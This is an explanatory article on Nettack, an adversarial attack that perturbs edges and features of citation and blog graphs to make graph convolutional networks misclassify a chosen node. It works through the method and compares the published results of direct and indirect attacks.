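# Nettack and direct versus indirect attacks on graph neural networks

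## What does it mean to attack one node in a graph?

Nettack is an algorithm for attacking graph neural networks, machine-learning models that classify items using their attributes and the links between them. Given one chosen item, Nettack searches for a few changes to links or attributes that make the model misclassify it. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann introduced Nettack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, which they presented at the data-mining conference KDD in 2018.

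An attacker of this kind can change the chosen item's own links and attributes, which is a direct attack, or change only other items around it, which is an indirect attack. Indirect attacks are possible because the data form a network. If a trained image classifier processes each picture separately, altering one picture cannot change how it classifies another.

### Node classification with a graph convolutional network

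A graph is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. In a citation network, each node is a paper, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. The models discussed here ignore the direction of the citation. Each paper has features, a row of ones and zeros recording which words of a fixed vocabulary it contains. It also has a class, which is its topic, such as "theory" or "probabilistic models". Node classification means predicting the topics of most papers from the whole graph and the known topics of a few. Citeseer, one of the networks Zügner and colleagues used, has 2,110 papers, about 3,700 citation links and a vocabulary of 3,703 words. They gave their model the topics of 20% of the papers, half for training and half for deciding when to stop training.

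Their main victim model, meaning the model whose prediction the attacker wants to change, was the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With two layers it computes

Z = softmax(Â σ(Â X W₁) W₂)

For a graph with N nodes, D features and K classes, the symbols are:

- X is the N × D table of features.
- Â is an N × N table built from the adjacency matrix A, in which A(u,v) is 1 if an edge joins u and v and 0 otherwise. To get Â, put a 1 in every diagonal entry of A, so that each node has a link to itself, then divide each entry (u,v) by √(d(u)·d(v)), where d(u) is the number of links of u, the self-link included.
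- W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, which training adjusts.
- σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
- softmax turns each row of scores into probabilities that add up to one.
- Z is the N × K output. Z(v,c) is the probability that node v belongs to class c.

Multiplying by Â replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. The formula does this twice. After the first multiplication, a paper's row includes its neighbours' words. After the second, it also includes words from the neighbours' neighbours, which the first multiplication had added to the neighbours' rows, but none from papers further away.

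In a chain of three papers, P–Q–R, d is 2 for P, 3 for Q and 2 for R, counting self-links. If we ignore σ, the weights in P's final row are the entries in P's row of Â², which are about 0.42 for P's own features, 0.34 for Q's and 0.17 for R's. So P's prediction depends partly on R, although no edge joins them. If R gains a link to a fourth paper, S, the words of S do not reach P because they are three steps away. But R's d rises to 3, which lowers its weight in P's row from 0.17 to about 0.14. An edge that leads out of the two-step neighbourhood can therefore still change the prediction a little, through the division by d.

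This averaging helps a classifier when the graph has homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. Papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, so a neighbour's words are extra evidence about a paper's topic. (Under heterophily, the opposite tendency, linked nodes mostly differ in class.) Kipf and Welling's GCN reached 81.5% accuracy on Cora, a citation network of machine-learning papers, while a network given only the features reached 55.1%. On Pubmed the gap was much smaller, 79.0% against 71.4%. The second step of averaging also helps. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 70.8% accuracy for a one-layer GCN and 79.8% for a two-layer one. When accuracy depends this much on edges, an attacker who can edit them can have a large effect on the classifier's predictions.

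### Evasion and poisoning

Researchers usually classify adversarial attacks by when the attacker acts. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a victim model that is already trained and stays fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data before the victim model is trained on it.

For a spam filter the two are easy to tell apart, since the training messages and the incoming messages are different data. In the citation network they are the same data. Training a GCN means choosing W₁ and W₂ to minimise

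L = − Σ ln Z(v, c(v)),

where the sum runs over the labelled nodes v and c(v) is the known class of v. Only labelled nodes appear in the sum, but each of their predictions depends on the words and edges of every node within two steps, labelled or not. The term for this arrangement, in which the nodes to classify are already present during training, is transductive learning. If someone adds a false citation to an unlabelled paper and the owner then trains the model again, the false citation is part of the training data. A change meant as evasion has become poisoning.

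Retraining can restore the correct prediction because the new weights fit the altered graph, as Zügner and colleagues pointed out in their conference slides. They therefore posed the attacker's problem in two levels. The attacker picks the altered graph that is worst for the target, given that the owner will then pick the best weights for it. The evasion version is easier to compute because it fixes the weights at their values for the clean graph. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, a survey by Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), wrote both versions as one formula, differing only in whether the weights come from the original graph or the modified one.

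Whether evasion or poisoning is the more realistic attack is debatable. Zügner and colleagues called evasion unrealistic in the transductive setting, and after comparing the two they reported only poisoning results. Sun and colleagues described the inductive setting, where a model trained on some examples classifies others it has never seen, as the most realistic in machine learning generally, but noted that few papers on attacking nodes had used it. Their example is a company that trains a model on a large public network and applies it to another party's private one. The model's weights stay fixed in that case, so evasion is the natural threat. Which attack is more realistic seems to depend on how often the owner retrains the model, which varies between deployments.

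### Margin, budget and knowledge

Researchers measure how much an attack has hurt a prediction using the classification margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. When the score is the probability Z, a paper that the model gives 0.7 for its true topic and 0.2 for the next most likely one has a margin of 0.5. The margin ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative margin means the model has misclassified the node. Some nodes have a negative margin even before an attack. Nettack's objective uses the logarithms of the probabilities, which changes the size of the margin but not its sign.

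The budget, Δ, limits how much the attacker may change. If A and X describe the original graph and A′ and X′ the altered one, Zügner and colleagues required

Σ |X(u,i) − X′(u,i)| + Σ |A(u,v) − A′(u,v)| ≤ Δ,

where the first sum runs over all nodes u and features i, and the second counts each pair of nodes once. Adding an edge, deleting an edge, and switching one word on or off in one paper each cost 1. In the experiments on victim models they set Δ to the target's number of edges plus two, because nodes with many edges are harder to attack. A paper with three citation links gets a budget of five. That is enough to delete every link it has and add two new ones, so a "small" change to the graph as a whole need not be small for the target. The budget is not the only limit, as Nettack also rejects changes that would disturb certain statistics of the graph.

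Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the victim model, including its learned weights. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Some papers use "black-box" more loosely, applying it to attackers who can see the model's internal representations of the nodes. Nettack is a grey-box attack by these definitions, because the attacker has the whole graph, all the features and the training labels, but no access to the victim model. The attacker trains a simplified GCN as a surrogate, uses it to choose the changes, and relies on those changes also working against the victim.

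It is a strong assumption that the attacker can see the whole graph, but Zügner and colleagues defended it as the right one for a worst-case analysis. They also tested a weaker attacker who saw only the part of Cora nearest the target. Direct attacks still did significant damage when the attacker saw 10% of the graph, but an indirect attacker had to see about 75% to do so.

### Direct and indirect attacks, defined

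Seeing a node is different from being able to change it. Zügner and colleagues separated the target node, v₀, whose predicted class the attacker wants to change, from a set 𝒜 of attacker nodes, which the attacker can manipulate. Every change must satisfy two conditions:

X′(u,i) ≠ X(u,i) ⇒ u ∈ 𝒜

A′(u,v) ≠ A(u,v) ⇒ u ∈ 𝒜 or v ∈ 𝒜

The attacker may change the features of attacker nodes only, and may add or delete an edge only if at least one of its ends is an attacker node. The attack is direct if the target v₀ is the only node in the set of attacker nodes 𝒜, so that 𝒜 = {v₀}, and indirect if v₀ is not in 𝒜. The paper's term for an indirect attack is "influencer attack", and other authors write "influence attack". An attack in which 𝒜 contains both the target and other nodes fits neither definition.

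The "or" in the second condition allows an indirect attack to make the same kind of change as a direct one. Suppose the attacker controls a paper u but not the target v₀. The edge between u and v₀ has one end in 𝒜, so the attacker may add or delete it, and the attack still counts as indirect because v₀ is outside 𝒜. If 𝒜 contained every node except the target, an "indirect" attacker could make every edge change available to a direct one, and many more. We would then learn little from comparing the two about whether modifying the target directly matters.

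GreatX, an open-source library of graph attacks, contains a port of Nettack that is stricter than the formula. In indirect mode, the candidate edges for each attacker node are the N − 2 that would connect it to any node other than the target. In direct mode, the candidates are the N − 1 edges that the target could have, so no edge is a candidate in both modes. GreatX and Nettack have different developers, so the port is only second-hand evidence about the original program. However, the exclusion is unlikely to be an accident, because a comment in the port describes it explicitly.

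The port treats a related case the same way. By default it looks for five attacker nodes among the target's neighbours, and if the target has fewer than five it fills the remaining places with nodes that have no link to the target. It ranks these extra nodes by the effect that a new edge to the target would have, but never adds that edge. (The port also picks the neighbours by score, whereas the paper describes a random choice of five.)

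A workable definition of an indirect attack therefore needs a condition that the formula lacks, which is that the target is not an attacker node and none of its edges change. The target keeps the same features and neighbours, so the attacker can influence it only through the neighbours' features and their other links.

With that clause, the distinction depends on where in the graph a change is made, not on who makes it. The examples in the slides by Zügner and colleagues fit this reading. For direct attacks, they list changing a website's content, unfollowing untrusted users, and buying likes or followers. Someone other than the target account's owner can do the last of these, because the bought accounts create the links. For indirect attacks, they list hijacking the target's friends and building a link farm. A fraudster could link a hijacked account to the target or change what else it links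 to. Only the second use is indirect in the sense that the code enforces.

### Where Nettack came from

Zügner and colleagues presented their paper as the first study of adversarial attacks on attributed graphs, meaning graphs whose nodes have features. Earlier related work included Torkamani and Lowd's 2013 study of adversarial noise in features, which concerned an older family of models that classify linked items together. Dai and colleagues published an attack on graph models at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2018, at about the same time as Nettack. Their attack used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which edges to change. Zügner and colleagues listed it as the second approach to the problem, published after their own, and noted that it did not change features, did not consider poisoning, and for node classification only deleted edges, whereas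 Nettack could also add them.

Direct and indirect attacks both differ from a global attack, which uses its budget to lower accuracy over the whole graph. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) describes a global attack carried out at training time. Nettack uses its whole budget on one node, so it can succeed completely while the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

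## How does Nettack choose which edges and features to change?

Written as a formula, the two-level problem that Zügner and colleagues posed, with the owner's retraining nested inside the attacker's search, is:

maximise over A′ and X′: max over c ≠ c_old of [ln Z*(v₀,c) − ln Z*(v₀,c_old)]

Z* is the GCN's output on the altered graph, using the weights that minimise the training loss L on that graph. c_old is the target's class on the original graph, either true or predicted. The expression in brackets is the log-probability of a wrong class minus that of c_old, and the attacker may use whichever wrong class makes this difference largest. The changes must stay within the budget, be limited to the edges and features of the chosen attacker nodes, and pass two tests meant to keep them unnoticeable.

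An attacker can't solve this by trying every possibility. For a Citeseer paper with three links and a budget of five changes, a direct attacker can switch any of 2,109 possible edges and any of 3,703 words, which makes 5,812 single changes and about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ sets of five. The attacker has to train a GCN to evaluate each set, so at one second per training run, the search would take more than a billion years. Even if the other limits ruled out nine in ten of the single changes, about 540 billion sets would remain.

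Calculus does not offer an easy way out either. Earlier attacks on training data replaced the inner problem with the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero at its minimum, and then followed gradients through that condition. Zügner and colleagues rejected this approach for graphs because edges and words are either present or absent, and because the model has too many weights. (Zügner and Günnemann did later compute gradients through the training process, for their 2019 global attack.)

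### The linear surrogate

In Nettack, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the original graph and then keeps its weights fixed, so testing a change requires no retraining. The search is therefore an evasion attack on the surrogate. For the victim model, the attack is a poisoning attack, because the owner trains that model on the altered graph.

The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function σ. Once σ is gone, the two multiplications by Â combine into one, and so do the two weight tables:

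softmax(Â Â X W₁ W₂) = softmax(Â² X W)

W is a single table with one row per feature and one column per class. The attacker can drop the softmax as well. The log-probability of a class is its score minus a quantity that is the same for all classes of that node, so the quantity cancels when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another. What remains is the surrogate loss:

Lₛ = max over c ≠ c_old of [Â²XW](v₀,c) − [Â²XW](v₀,c_old)

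This is the classification margin with its sign reversed, on the scale of log-probabilities. When Lₛ is above zero, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

In the formula, each row of XW holds the class scores that one node's own words would give it. The target's row of Â² holds the weight of each node in the target's prediction, and the target's scores are the weighted sum of the nodes' scores. Changing an edge alters only the weights, and changing one of a node's words alters only that node's row of XW, so Nettack can treat the two kinds of change separately.

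Removing σ seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) notes that SGC, a linear version of GCN that other researchers had proposed as a classifier, uses the same formula and gives competitive results. Fixing the weights is a bigger simplification, because the owner's new weights will differ from the attacker's. In their 2019 summary of the work, Zügner and colleagues justified it by saying that it makes the problem easier and that, in their experiments, the attacks still did severe damage to retrained models.

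### Scoring an edge

The score of an edge change is the surrogate loss after the change. To compute this score, the attacker needs the target's row of the updated Â². Recomputing Â² in full for each of thousands of candidates would be far too slow, but most of that computation is unnecessary.

Written out, an entry of Â² is

Â²(u,v) = 1/√(d(u)·d(v)) × Σ 1/d(k),

where the sum runs over every node k that has a link to both u and v, counting self-links. In other words, each two-step route from u to v contributes 1/d of its middle node.

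When the attacker adds or deletes the edge between m and n, only the link counts d(m) and d(n) change, each by one. Some two-step routes open or close, but any route that uses this edge has m or n in the middle, so at most two terms of the sum can change. Theorem 5.1 in the paper turns this into an update rule. Nettack multiplies the old entry by the old square root to recover the sum, subtracts the old terms for m and n, adds the new ones, and divides by the new square root. The result is exact, and the number of operations doesn't depend on the size of the graph.

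Most entries in the target's row are zero, because only nodes within two steps of the target have any weight. The attacker updates the affected entries and multiplies the row by XW to get the new lead. The score allows the leading wrong class to differ between candidate edges.

### Scoring a feature

Words are simpler, since the surrogate is linear in X. Let c be the wrong class that currently leads. Adding word i to node u changes the lead of c by

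Υ(u,i) = Â²(v₀,u) × [W(i,c) − W(i,c_old)],

and deleting the word changes it by the same amount in the other direction. The first factor is the weight of node u in the target's prediction. The second is how strongly the word favours the wrong class over the original one. If Υ is positive, the attacker gains by adding the word to a node that lacks it. If Υ is negative, the attacker gains by deleting the word from a node that has it.

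The gradient Υ gives the exact change in the loss while c is fixed, because the loss is then linear in the features. But a word change could alter which wrong class ranks highest. The real loss would then be higher than the score, so the score can understate the effect of a word but never overstate it.

### The greedy loop

With both kinds of score available, the algorithm is short:

1. Train the surrogate on the original graph and fix W.
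2. List the allowed edge changes. Each must have an attacker node at one end at least, and must keep the graph's degree distribution close to the original.
3. Score every edge on the list and keep the best one.
4. Score every allowed word change on the attacker nodes and keep the best one.
5. Make whichever of the two changes has the higher score.
6. Go back to step 2, using the altered graph, until the budget runs out.

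The loop keeps making changes until it has used the whole budget, even after the surrogate misclassifies the target. The extra changes widen the wrong class's lead, which is sensible when the real victim is a different model, since a narrow lead on the surrogate might not carry over.

Step 5 compares edge changes directly with word changes, since each uses one unit of the budget. On Cora, Zügner and colleagues compared the full algorithm with versions that could change only edges or only words. Edge changes raised the surrogate loss more than word changes did. The full algorithm did best, and needed about three changes on average to make the surrogate misclassify the target.

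### A worked example

In one example of a direct attack, the attacker can only add edges. The target t has two neighbours, p and q, which have no other links. The graph also contains pairs of nodes from another class, such as g and h, and the nodes in each pair are linked only to each other. The attacker can link t to one member of a pair.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we give each node one number, its score for the wrong class minus its score for the true class. We assume this number is −1 for t, p and q, and +1 for every node in the pairs. The surrogate loss is then the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the node's weight in the target's row of Â².

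Before the attack, d is 3 for t and 2 for p and q, counting self-links. The entries of Â² are:

- for t itself, (1/3) × (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 0.4444;
- for p, and likewise for q, (1/√6) × (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.3402.

All three nodes have score −1, so the loss is −(0.4444 + 0.3402 + 0.3402) = −1.125, and the surrogate classifies the target correctly.

Now add the edge between t and g. This raises d(t) from 3 to 4 and d(g) from 2 to 3. To update the target's own weight with Theorem 5.1, start from the old sum, 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.3333. The term for t falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and a new route, from t to g and back, adds 1/3. The new sum is 1.5833. Dividing by √(4 × 4) = 4 gives 0.3958. The other entries are:

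- for p, and likewise for q, (1/√8) × (1/4 + 1/2) = 0.2652;
- for g, (1/√12) × (1/4 + 1/3) = 0.1684;
- for h, (1/√8) × (1/3) = 0.1179.

| Node | Score | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| t (target) | −1 | 0.4444 | 0.3958 |
| p | −1 | 0.3402 | 0.2652 |
| q | −1 | 0.3402 | 0.2652 |
| g | +1 | 0 | 0.1684 |
| h | +1 | 0 | 0.1179 |
| **Surrogate loss** | | **−1.125** | **−0.640** |

The one new edge helps the attacker by bringing in g and h, which add 0.286 to the loss, and by diluting the weights of t, p and q, which adds another 0.199.

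After this step the attacker scores all the candidates again. Linking t to h, the other member of the same pair, would give −0.369, while linking it to a member of a fresh pair gives −0.330. The fresh pair wins here and at each later step, so the loss develops as follows:

| Edges added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate loss | −1.125 | −0.640 | −0.330 | −0.104 | +0.075 |

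The fourth edge flips the prediction. Under Zügner and colleagues' rule, a target with two links has a budget of four changes, so the attack succeeds on the last one allowed.

Each edge raises the loss by less than the one before, from 0.48 for the first to 0.18 for the last. An attacker who scored the candidates only once and added up the scores would expect a loss of +0.330 after three edges and might stop there. The actual loss is −0.104, and the surrogate still classifies the target correctly, so the loop has to rescore the candidates after every change.

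### What a greedy search can miss

Rescoring accounts only for the changes already made. The same example shows this limitation if the attacker may also delete edges and has a budget of three changes. The greedy loop first adds an edge, reaching −0.640. Adding a second edge would give −0.330 and deleting the link to p would give −0.371, so the loop adds the second edge. Its best third move is a deletion, which brings it to −0.047 and does not flip the prediction.

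A better set of three changes is to add one edge and delete both original links. Then t, g and h form a chain, and the target's row of weights is 0.4167, 0.3402 and 0.1667. The loss is +0.090, so the attack succeeds. The greedy loop misses this set because the first deletion scores slightly worse than a second addition and helps only when the other deletion follows.

GreatX, the library with a port of Nettack, would not find this solution either, but for a different reason. By default, it rejects any deletion that leaves a node with no links, and this solution would leave both p and q with none.

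Edges interact like this in real graphs too. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) took a two-layer GCN on a version of Cora and sampled pairs of possible edge changes that shared a node. For every node they examined, they found several pairs in which each change alone moved the loss in one direction but the two together moved it in the other. Their own attack keeps a population of complete sets of edge changes instead of choosing edges one at a time. It runs the model on each set and combines the best sets into new ones. Their finding shows that a greedy, one-step search can miss good combinations, but they did not measure how much this weakens Nettack or how often it makes Nettack fail.

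### Exact scores and gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as an input changes by a tiny amount. The gradient is a good guide for pixels because they can change by tiny amounts. An edge is either absent or present, so the gradient may poorly predict how much adding one would change the loss.

In the worked example, suppose the link between t and g could have any strength between 0 and 1, and that this strength counts towards d(t) and d(g). At strength 0, the slope of the surrogate loss is 0.934. An attacker who extrapolated from that slope would expect adding the edge to raise the loss from −1.125 to −0.191, but the loss rises only to −0.640. At strength 1, the slope is 0.219, so an attacker considering deleting the edge would underestimate the effect by more than half. The true change, 0.485, is the average slope over the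 whole interval.

The slope can also have the wrong sign. If the graph stays the same but g has a score of −3 and h a score of +3, the slope at strength 0 is −0.019, so a gradient attacker would conclude that linking t to g would slightly lower the loss. In fact, adding the full edge raises the loss by 0.047. Zügner and colleagues compared the gradient with the actual change in loss for several entries of A, and in two of their plots the signs did not match.

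Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) plotted the gradient for four candidate edges as each went from "no edge" to "edge". The single value that earlier methods had used was too high for three of them and too low for the fourth. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) attributed the failures of standard image attacks on graphs to inaccurate gradients. It instead added up the gradients at many points between the edge's two states, which approximates the true change.

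How much does exact scoring gain in practice? Zügner and colleagues compared Nettack with a direct attack that chose edges by gradient, adapted from the fast gradient sign method for images. They retrained a GCN after each attack and counted the targets it still classified correctly:

| Network | No attack | Gradient attack | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90% | 3% | 1% |
| Citeseer | 88% | 7% | 2% |
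| PolBlogs | 93% | 41% | 6% |

The gradient attack did nearly as well as Nettack on the two citation networks, where Nettack had the advantage of also changing words. PolBlogs, a network of political blogs, has no features, so both attacks could change only edges. Nettack's large lead on that network is therefore better evidence for exact scoring, although it comes from one network and a comparison with a simple gradient method.

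Gradient attacks have improved since then. SGA, a method by Li and colleagues, recomputes the gradients after every edge change, much as Nettack recomputes its scores. When the surrogate is very confident, its probabilities round to 0 and 1 and the gradients vanish, so SGA divides the surrogate's raw scores by a constant before applying the softmax. Nettack avoids this problem because it compares the raw scores without computing probabilities.

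Nettack computes exact scores for the surrogate, which only approximates the victim. A gradient attacker with access to the victim can work on the real model, including its nonlinearity σ, but gets only approximate scores. The exact update of Theorem 5.1 depends on the surrogate being linear. With σ, the attacker would have to rerun at least part of the model for every candidate edge.

### Running time

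The running time of Nettack grows in proportion to

Δ · |𝒜| · (N · th + D),

where |𝒜| is the number of attacker nodes and th is the number of nodes within two steps of the target. Each of the Δ rounds considers up to N edges for every attacker node, and each edge requires updating about th entries of the target's row. Each round also considers up to D words per attacker node, at a fixed cost per word. Checking the limits on unnoticeability takes a fixed time per candidate and does not affect the formula. When Zügner and colleagues timed the program, the running time did rise in a straight line with the number of changes and with the number of attacker nodes. They scored the edges one after another, but nothing prevents an attacker from scoring them in parallel.

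The factor N adds the most computation. Li and colleagues estimated th as the square of the average number of links per node. Pubmed has 19,717 papers with 4.5 links each on average, so multiplying N by th gives about 400,000 updates for every edge that a direct attack changes. For the network of Reddit posts they also used, which has 232,965 nodes and nearly 100 links per node, the same estimate gives over two billion updates per edge.

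Almost all of this effort goes into edges that Nettack then rejects. SGA saves time by ignoring most of them. It uses only the part of the graph within two steps of the target, plus a few outside nodes from the wrong class with the highest probability under the surrogate. The number of added nodes equals the number of changes the budget allows. On Pubmed, Li and colleagues measured speedups over Nettack of up to 1,976 times for direct attacks and 5,753 times for indirect ones. Memory is less of a problem for Nettack because it needs only a list of existing edges, not a full N × N table.

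### Nettack-In, the indirect variant

For indirect attacks, Zügner and colleagues used a variant called Nettack-In, which replaces the target in the attacker set 𝒜 with five nodes picked at random from the target's neighbourhood. The surrogate, the scores and the loop are unchanged, and the algorithm still maximises the target's surrogate loss. Each round takes about five times as long because there are five attacker nodes instead of one.

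In the worked example, the only possible attacker nodes are p and q. The best first move is to link one of them, say p, to g, a member of a pair. This raises d(p) from 2 to 3, which cuts the weight of p in the target's row from 0.3402 to 0.2222. The target's own weight falls from 0.4444 to 0.3889 because the route from t to p and back has less weight. Node g is two steps from t and gets a weight of 0.1111, while node h is three steps away and gets none. The surrogate loss is −0.840, compared with −0.640 for the best first move of the direct attack, whose new edge puts g one step from the target and h two steps away.

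In this example, word changes lose less of their effect when they are indirect. Adding a word to p has 77% of the effect of adding it to t, because p's weight is 0.3402 and t's is 0.4444. When the target has many neighbours, each neighbour usually has a smaller weight, so its words have less effect.

Choosing neighbours at random can weaken the attack, because some neighbours have much more weight in the target's prediction than others and a random draw may leave out the best ones. Li and colleagues avoided this in their indirect attacks by making every neighbour of the target an attacker node, but this makes Nettack even slower on targets with many links.

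## How much stronger are direct attacks than indirect ones?

In the worked example, the best first move of the direct attack raised the surrogate loss by 0.485, and that of the indirect attack raised it by 0.285, nearly 60% as much. On real networks, indirect attacks usually fall much further behind direct ones. The main evidence is the experiment in the 2018 paper and two later studies that measured how many edges an attacker has to change.

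### The 2018 experiment

Zügner and colleagues attacked nodes in three networks: Citeseer, PolBlogs and Cora-ML, a version of Cora. PolBlogs has 1,222 blogs and 16,714 links between them. Cora-ML has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links according to their paper, but 2,485 papers and 5,069 links according to their conference slides, so it is unclear which version they used.

They divided each network into labelled and unlabelled nodes at random, five times over. For each split they trained the surrogate and picked 40 targets from the unlabelled nodes that it classified correctly:

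- the 10 nodes with the highest classification margin;
- the 10 nodes with the lowest margin;
- 20 more nodes at random.

The attacker's budget was the target's number of links plus two. After each attack, the victim model was trained ten times on the altered graph to measure how often it classified the target correctly. With 40 targets, five splits and ten training runs, each percentage summarises about 2,000 results.

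The experiments compared Nettack and its indirect variant, Nettack-In, with two simpler direct attacks. One was the gradient attack described earlier, and the other added edges between the target and randomly chosen nodes of other classes. The table gives the share of targets that the GCN still classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
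| Direct: Nettack | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Direct: gradient | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Direct: random edges | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Indirect: Nettack-In | 67% | 62% | 86% |

Without an attack, the GCN misclassified about a tenth of the targets, although the surrogate had classified all of them correctly. The GCN is a different model, and the surrogate had only narrowly got a quarter of the targets right. The fairest measure of an attack is therefore how far it lowered the share of targets classified correctly from the value in the first row. Direct Nettack lowered it by 89 percentage points on Cora-ML, 86 on Citeseer and 87 on PolBlogs, and Nettack-In lowered it by 23, 26 and 7. By this measure, the direct attack was three to four times as strong on the citation networks and about twelve times as strong on PolBlogs. These ratios probably understate the difference, because the direct attack brought the share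 so close to zero that it could hardly fall further.

Random direct edges also did more damage on all three networks than Nettack-In, which searches carefully but can only change the target's neighbours. The difference was 50 points on PolBlogs but only two on Citeseer, which could be chance. In their 2019 summary, Zügner and colleagues changed the Cora-ML figure for Nettack-In from 67% to 64%, which narrows the difference there without reversing it. The random attacker did have one advantage, because it knew the true class of every node, while Nettack gets only the training labels.

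PolBlogs has two classes, liberal and conservative, which probably explains why random edges worked so well. A liberal blog with 20 links has a budget of 22, so the random attacker gives it 22 new conservative neighbours, more than all its old ones. On Cora-ML the new neighbours are spread over six other classes, and the target's own class may still be the most common one around it.

Nettack-In used five randomly chosen neighbours and had the same budget as the direct attack, which for most papers means only a handful of changes. Stronger indirect attacks are possible, and later studies found that a larger budget makes a considerable difference.

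All the figures in the table are for poisoning. Zügner and colleagues also tested evasion on Cora-ML, but they plotted each target's margin and gave no percentages. The direct attack pushed almost every target's margin below zero with or without retraining, and the indirect attack succeeded less often in both cases.

### Transfer to other victim models

The attacker chooses the changes using a linear GCN, so success against a real GCN might only show that the two models are alike. Zügner and colleagues therefore trained two less similar models, Column Network (CLN) and DeepWalk, on the same altered graphs. Like a GCN, CLN is a neural network that combines each node's features with information from its neighbours. DeepWalk ignores features, so the attacks on it changed only edges. It takes random walks through the graph and gives nodes that occur close together on the walks similar lists of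 numbers. A simple classifier then predicts classes from those numbers.

| Victim model | Network | No attack | Direct (Nettack) | Indirect (Nettack-In) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLN | Cora-ML | 82% | 17% | 68% |
| CLN | Citeseer | 71% | 20% | 54% |
| CLN | PolBlogs | 63% | 47% | 62% |
| DeepWalk | Cora-ML | 84% | 2% | 59% |
| DeepWalk | Citeseer | 76% | 1% | 48% |
| DeepWalk | PolBlogs | 92% | 6% | 91% |

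The "no attack" column follows the conference poster by Zügner and colleagues. The paper has the same numbers with CLN and DeepWalk swapped, which is almost certainly a mistake. In the paper's order, DeepWalk would classify 63% of the PolBlogs targets correctly before the indirect attack and 91% after it, so the attack would have raised its accuracy by 28 points. The slides also list DeepWalk at 83.8% on Cora-ML, which matches the poster, and the 2019 summary keeps the poster's order. Zügner and colleagues' corrections page lists only a wrong sign in one equation, not the swap.

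CLN's accuracy on PolBlogs without an attack is uncertain, because the 2019 summary gives 82% and the poster gives 63%. The indirect attack lowered accuracy by 20 points if the summary is correct, or by one point if the poster is.

The direct attack transferred to DeepWalk almost in full, even though DeepWalk has no graph convolution. CLN resisted it better, especially on PolBlogs. The indirect attack did slightly more damage to DeepWalk than to the GCN on both citation networks, with a fall of 28 points on Citeseer. Random direct edges did more damage than the indirect attack in all nine combinations of victim model and network.

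### Well-connected targets and partial knowledge

Zügner and colleagues also reported the share of correct classifications separately for targets with few and many links:

| Links of the target | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–20 | 21–100 | Over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.8% | 82.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct (Nettack) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

In the breakdown, which covers only the direct attack, well-connected targets were slightly harder to attack, even though the budget grows with the number of links. A target with 150 links has a budget of 152 changes, so the last column does not show that such a node is easy to attack with a few edges.

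To test an attacker who knows only part of the graph, Zügner and colleagues extracted a subgraph of Cora-ML around each target. They included the target's neighbours first, then the nodes two steps away, and so on until the subgraph reached the desired size. The attacker trained the surrogate on this subgraph alone and chose all the changes within it. The researchers then made the same changes in the full graph and trained a GCN on that.

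A direct attack needed only 10% of the graph, about 250 to 280 papers, though the attacker had to make more changes than with the whole graph in view. An indirect attack needed about 75%. A likely reason is that a direct attacker only has to find a few papers from a suitable wrong class, and even a small part of the graph contains some. An indirect attacker's changes have much smaller effects, so errors in a surrogate trained on little data matter more.

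Cutting the graph this way favours the attacker, because the piece always contains the nodes that matter most to the target's prediction. An attacker who saw a random 10% of the papers would often miss most of the target's neighbours.

### How many edges each attack needs

We can't work out from the 2018 figures how many more changes an indirect attack would need to match a direct one, because the direct attack nearly always succeeds when it can make two more changes than the target has links. In *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification*, Miller, Çamurcu and colleagues (2020) ran indirect Nettack on randomly chosen targets, changing up to 50 edges for each, and recorded how many changes it took before the GCN misclassified 20%, 50% and 80% of the targets. Their figures are averages over five trials, interpolated between whole numbers of edges.

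| Network | 20% success | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 1.5 | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| Cora | 2.0 | 5.2 | 13.8 |

An indirect attack can get half of the papers misclassified with three to five edges, but the next 30% of the targets take about nine more edges. On PolBlogs, 50 changes were usually too few, so an attack there counted as successful once the model gave the true class a probability below 60%. Meeting even this weaker criterion took about 42 changes for half of the blogs.

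Changing words as well as edges made little difference to these results, and an indirect attacker who could change only words needed a far larger budget.

Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks*, tested direct and indirect attacks side by side. They picked 25 random targets that the model classified correctly and repeated the experiment five times, so each percentage is based on 125 attacks. The attacks changed only edges, up to 20 in a direct attack and up to 50 in an indirect one. This is how often Nettack succeeded against a GCN:

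| Network | Direct, 5 edges | Direct, 10 | Direct, 20 | Indirect, 10 edges | Indirect, 30 | Indirect, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 94% | 99% | 100% | 68% | 85% | 87% |
| Cora | 93% | 99% | 100% | 57% | 90% | 94% |
| PolBlogs | 47% | 68% | 82% | 16% | 29% | 34% |
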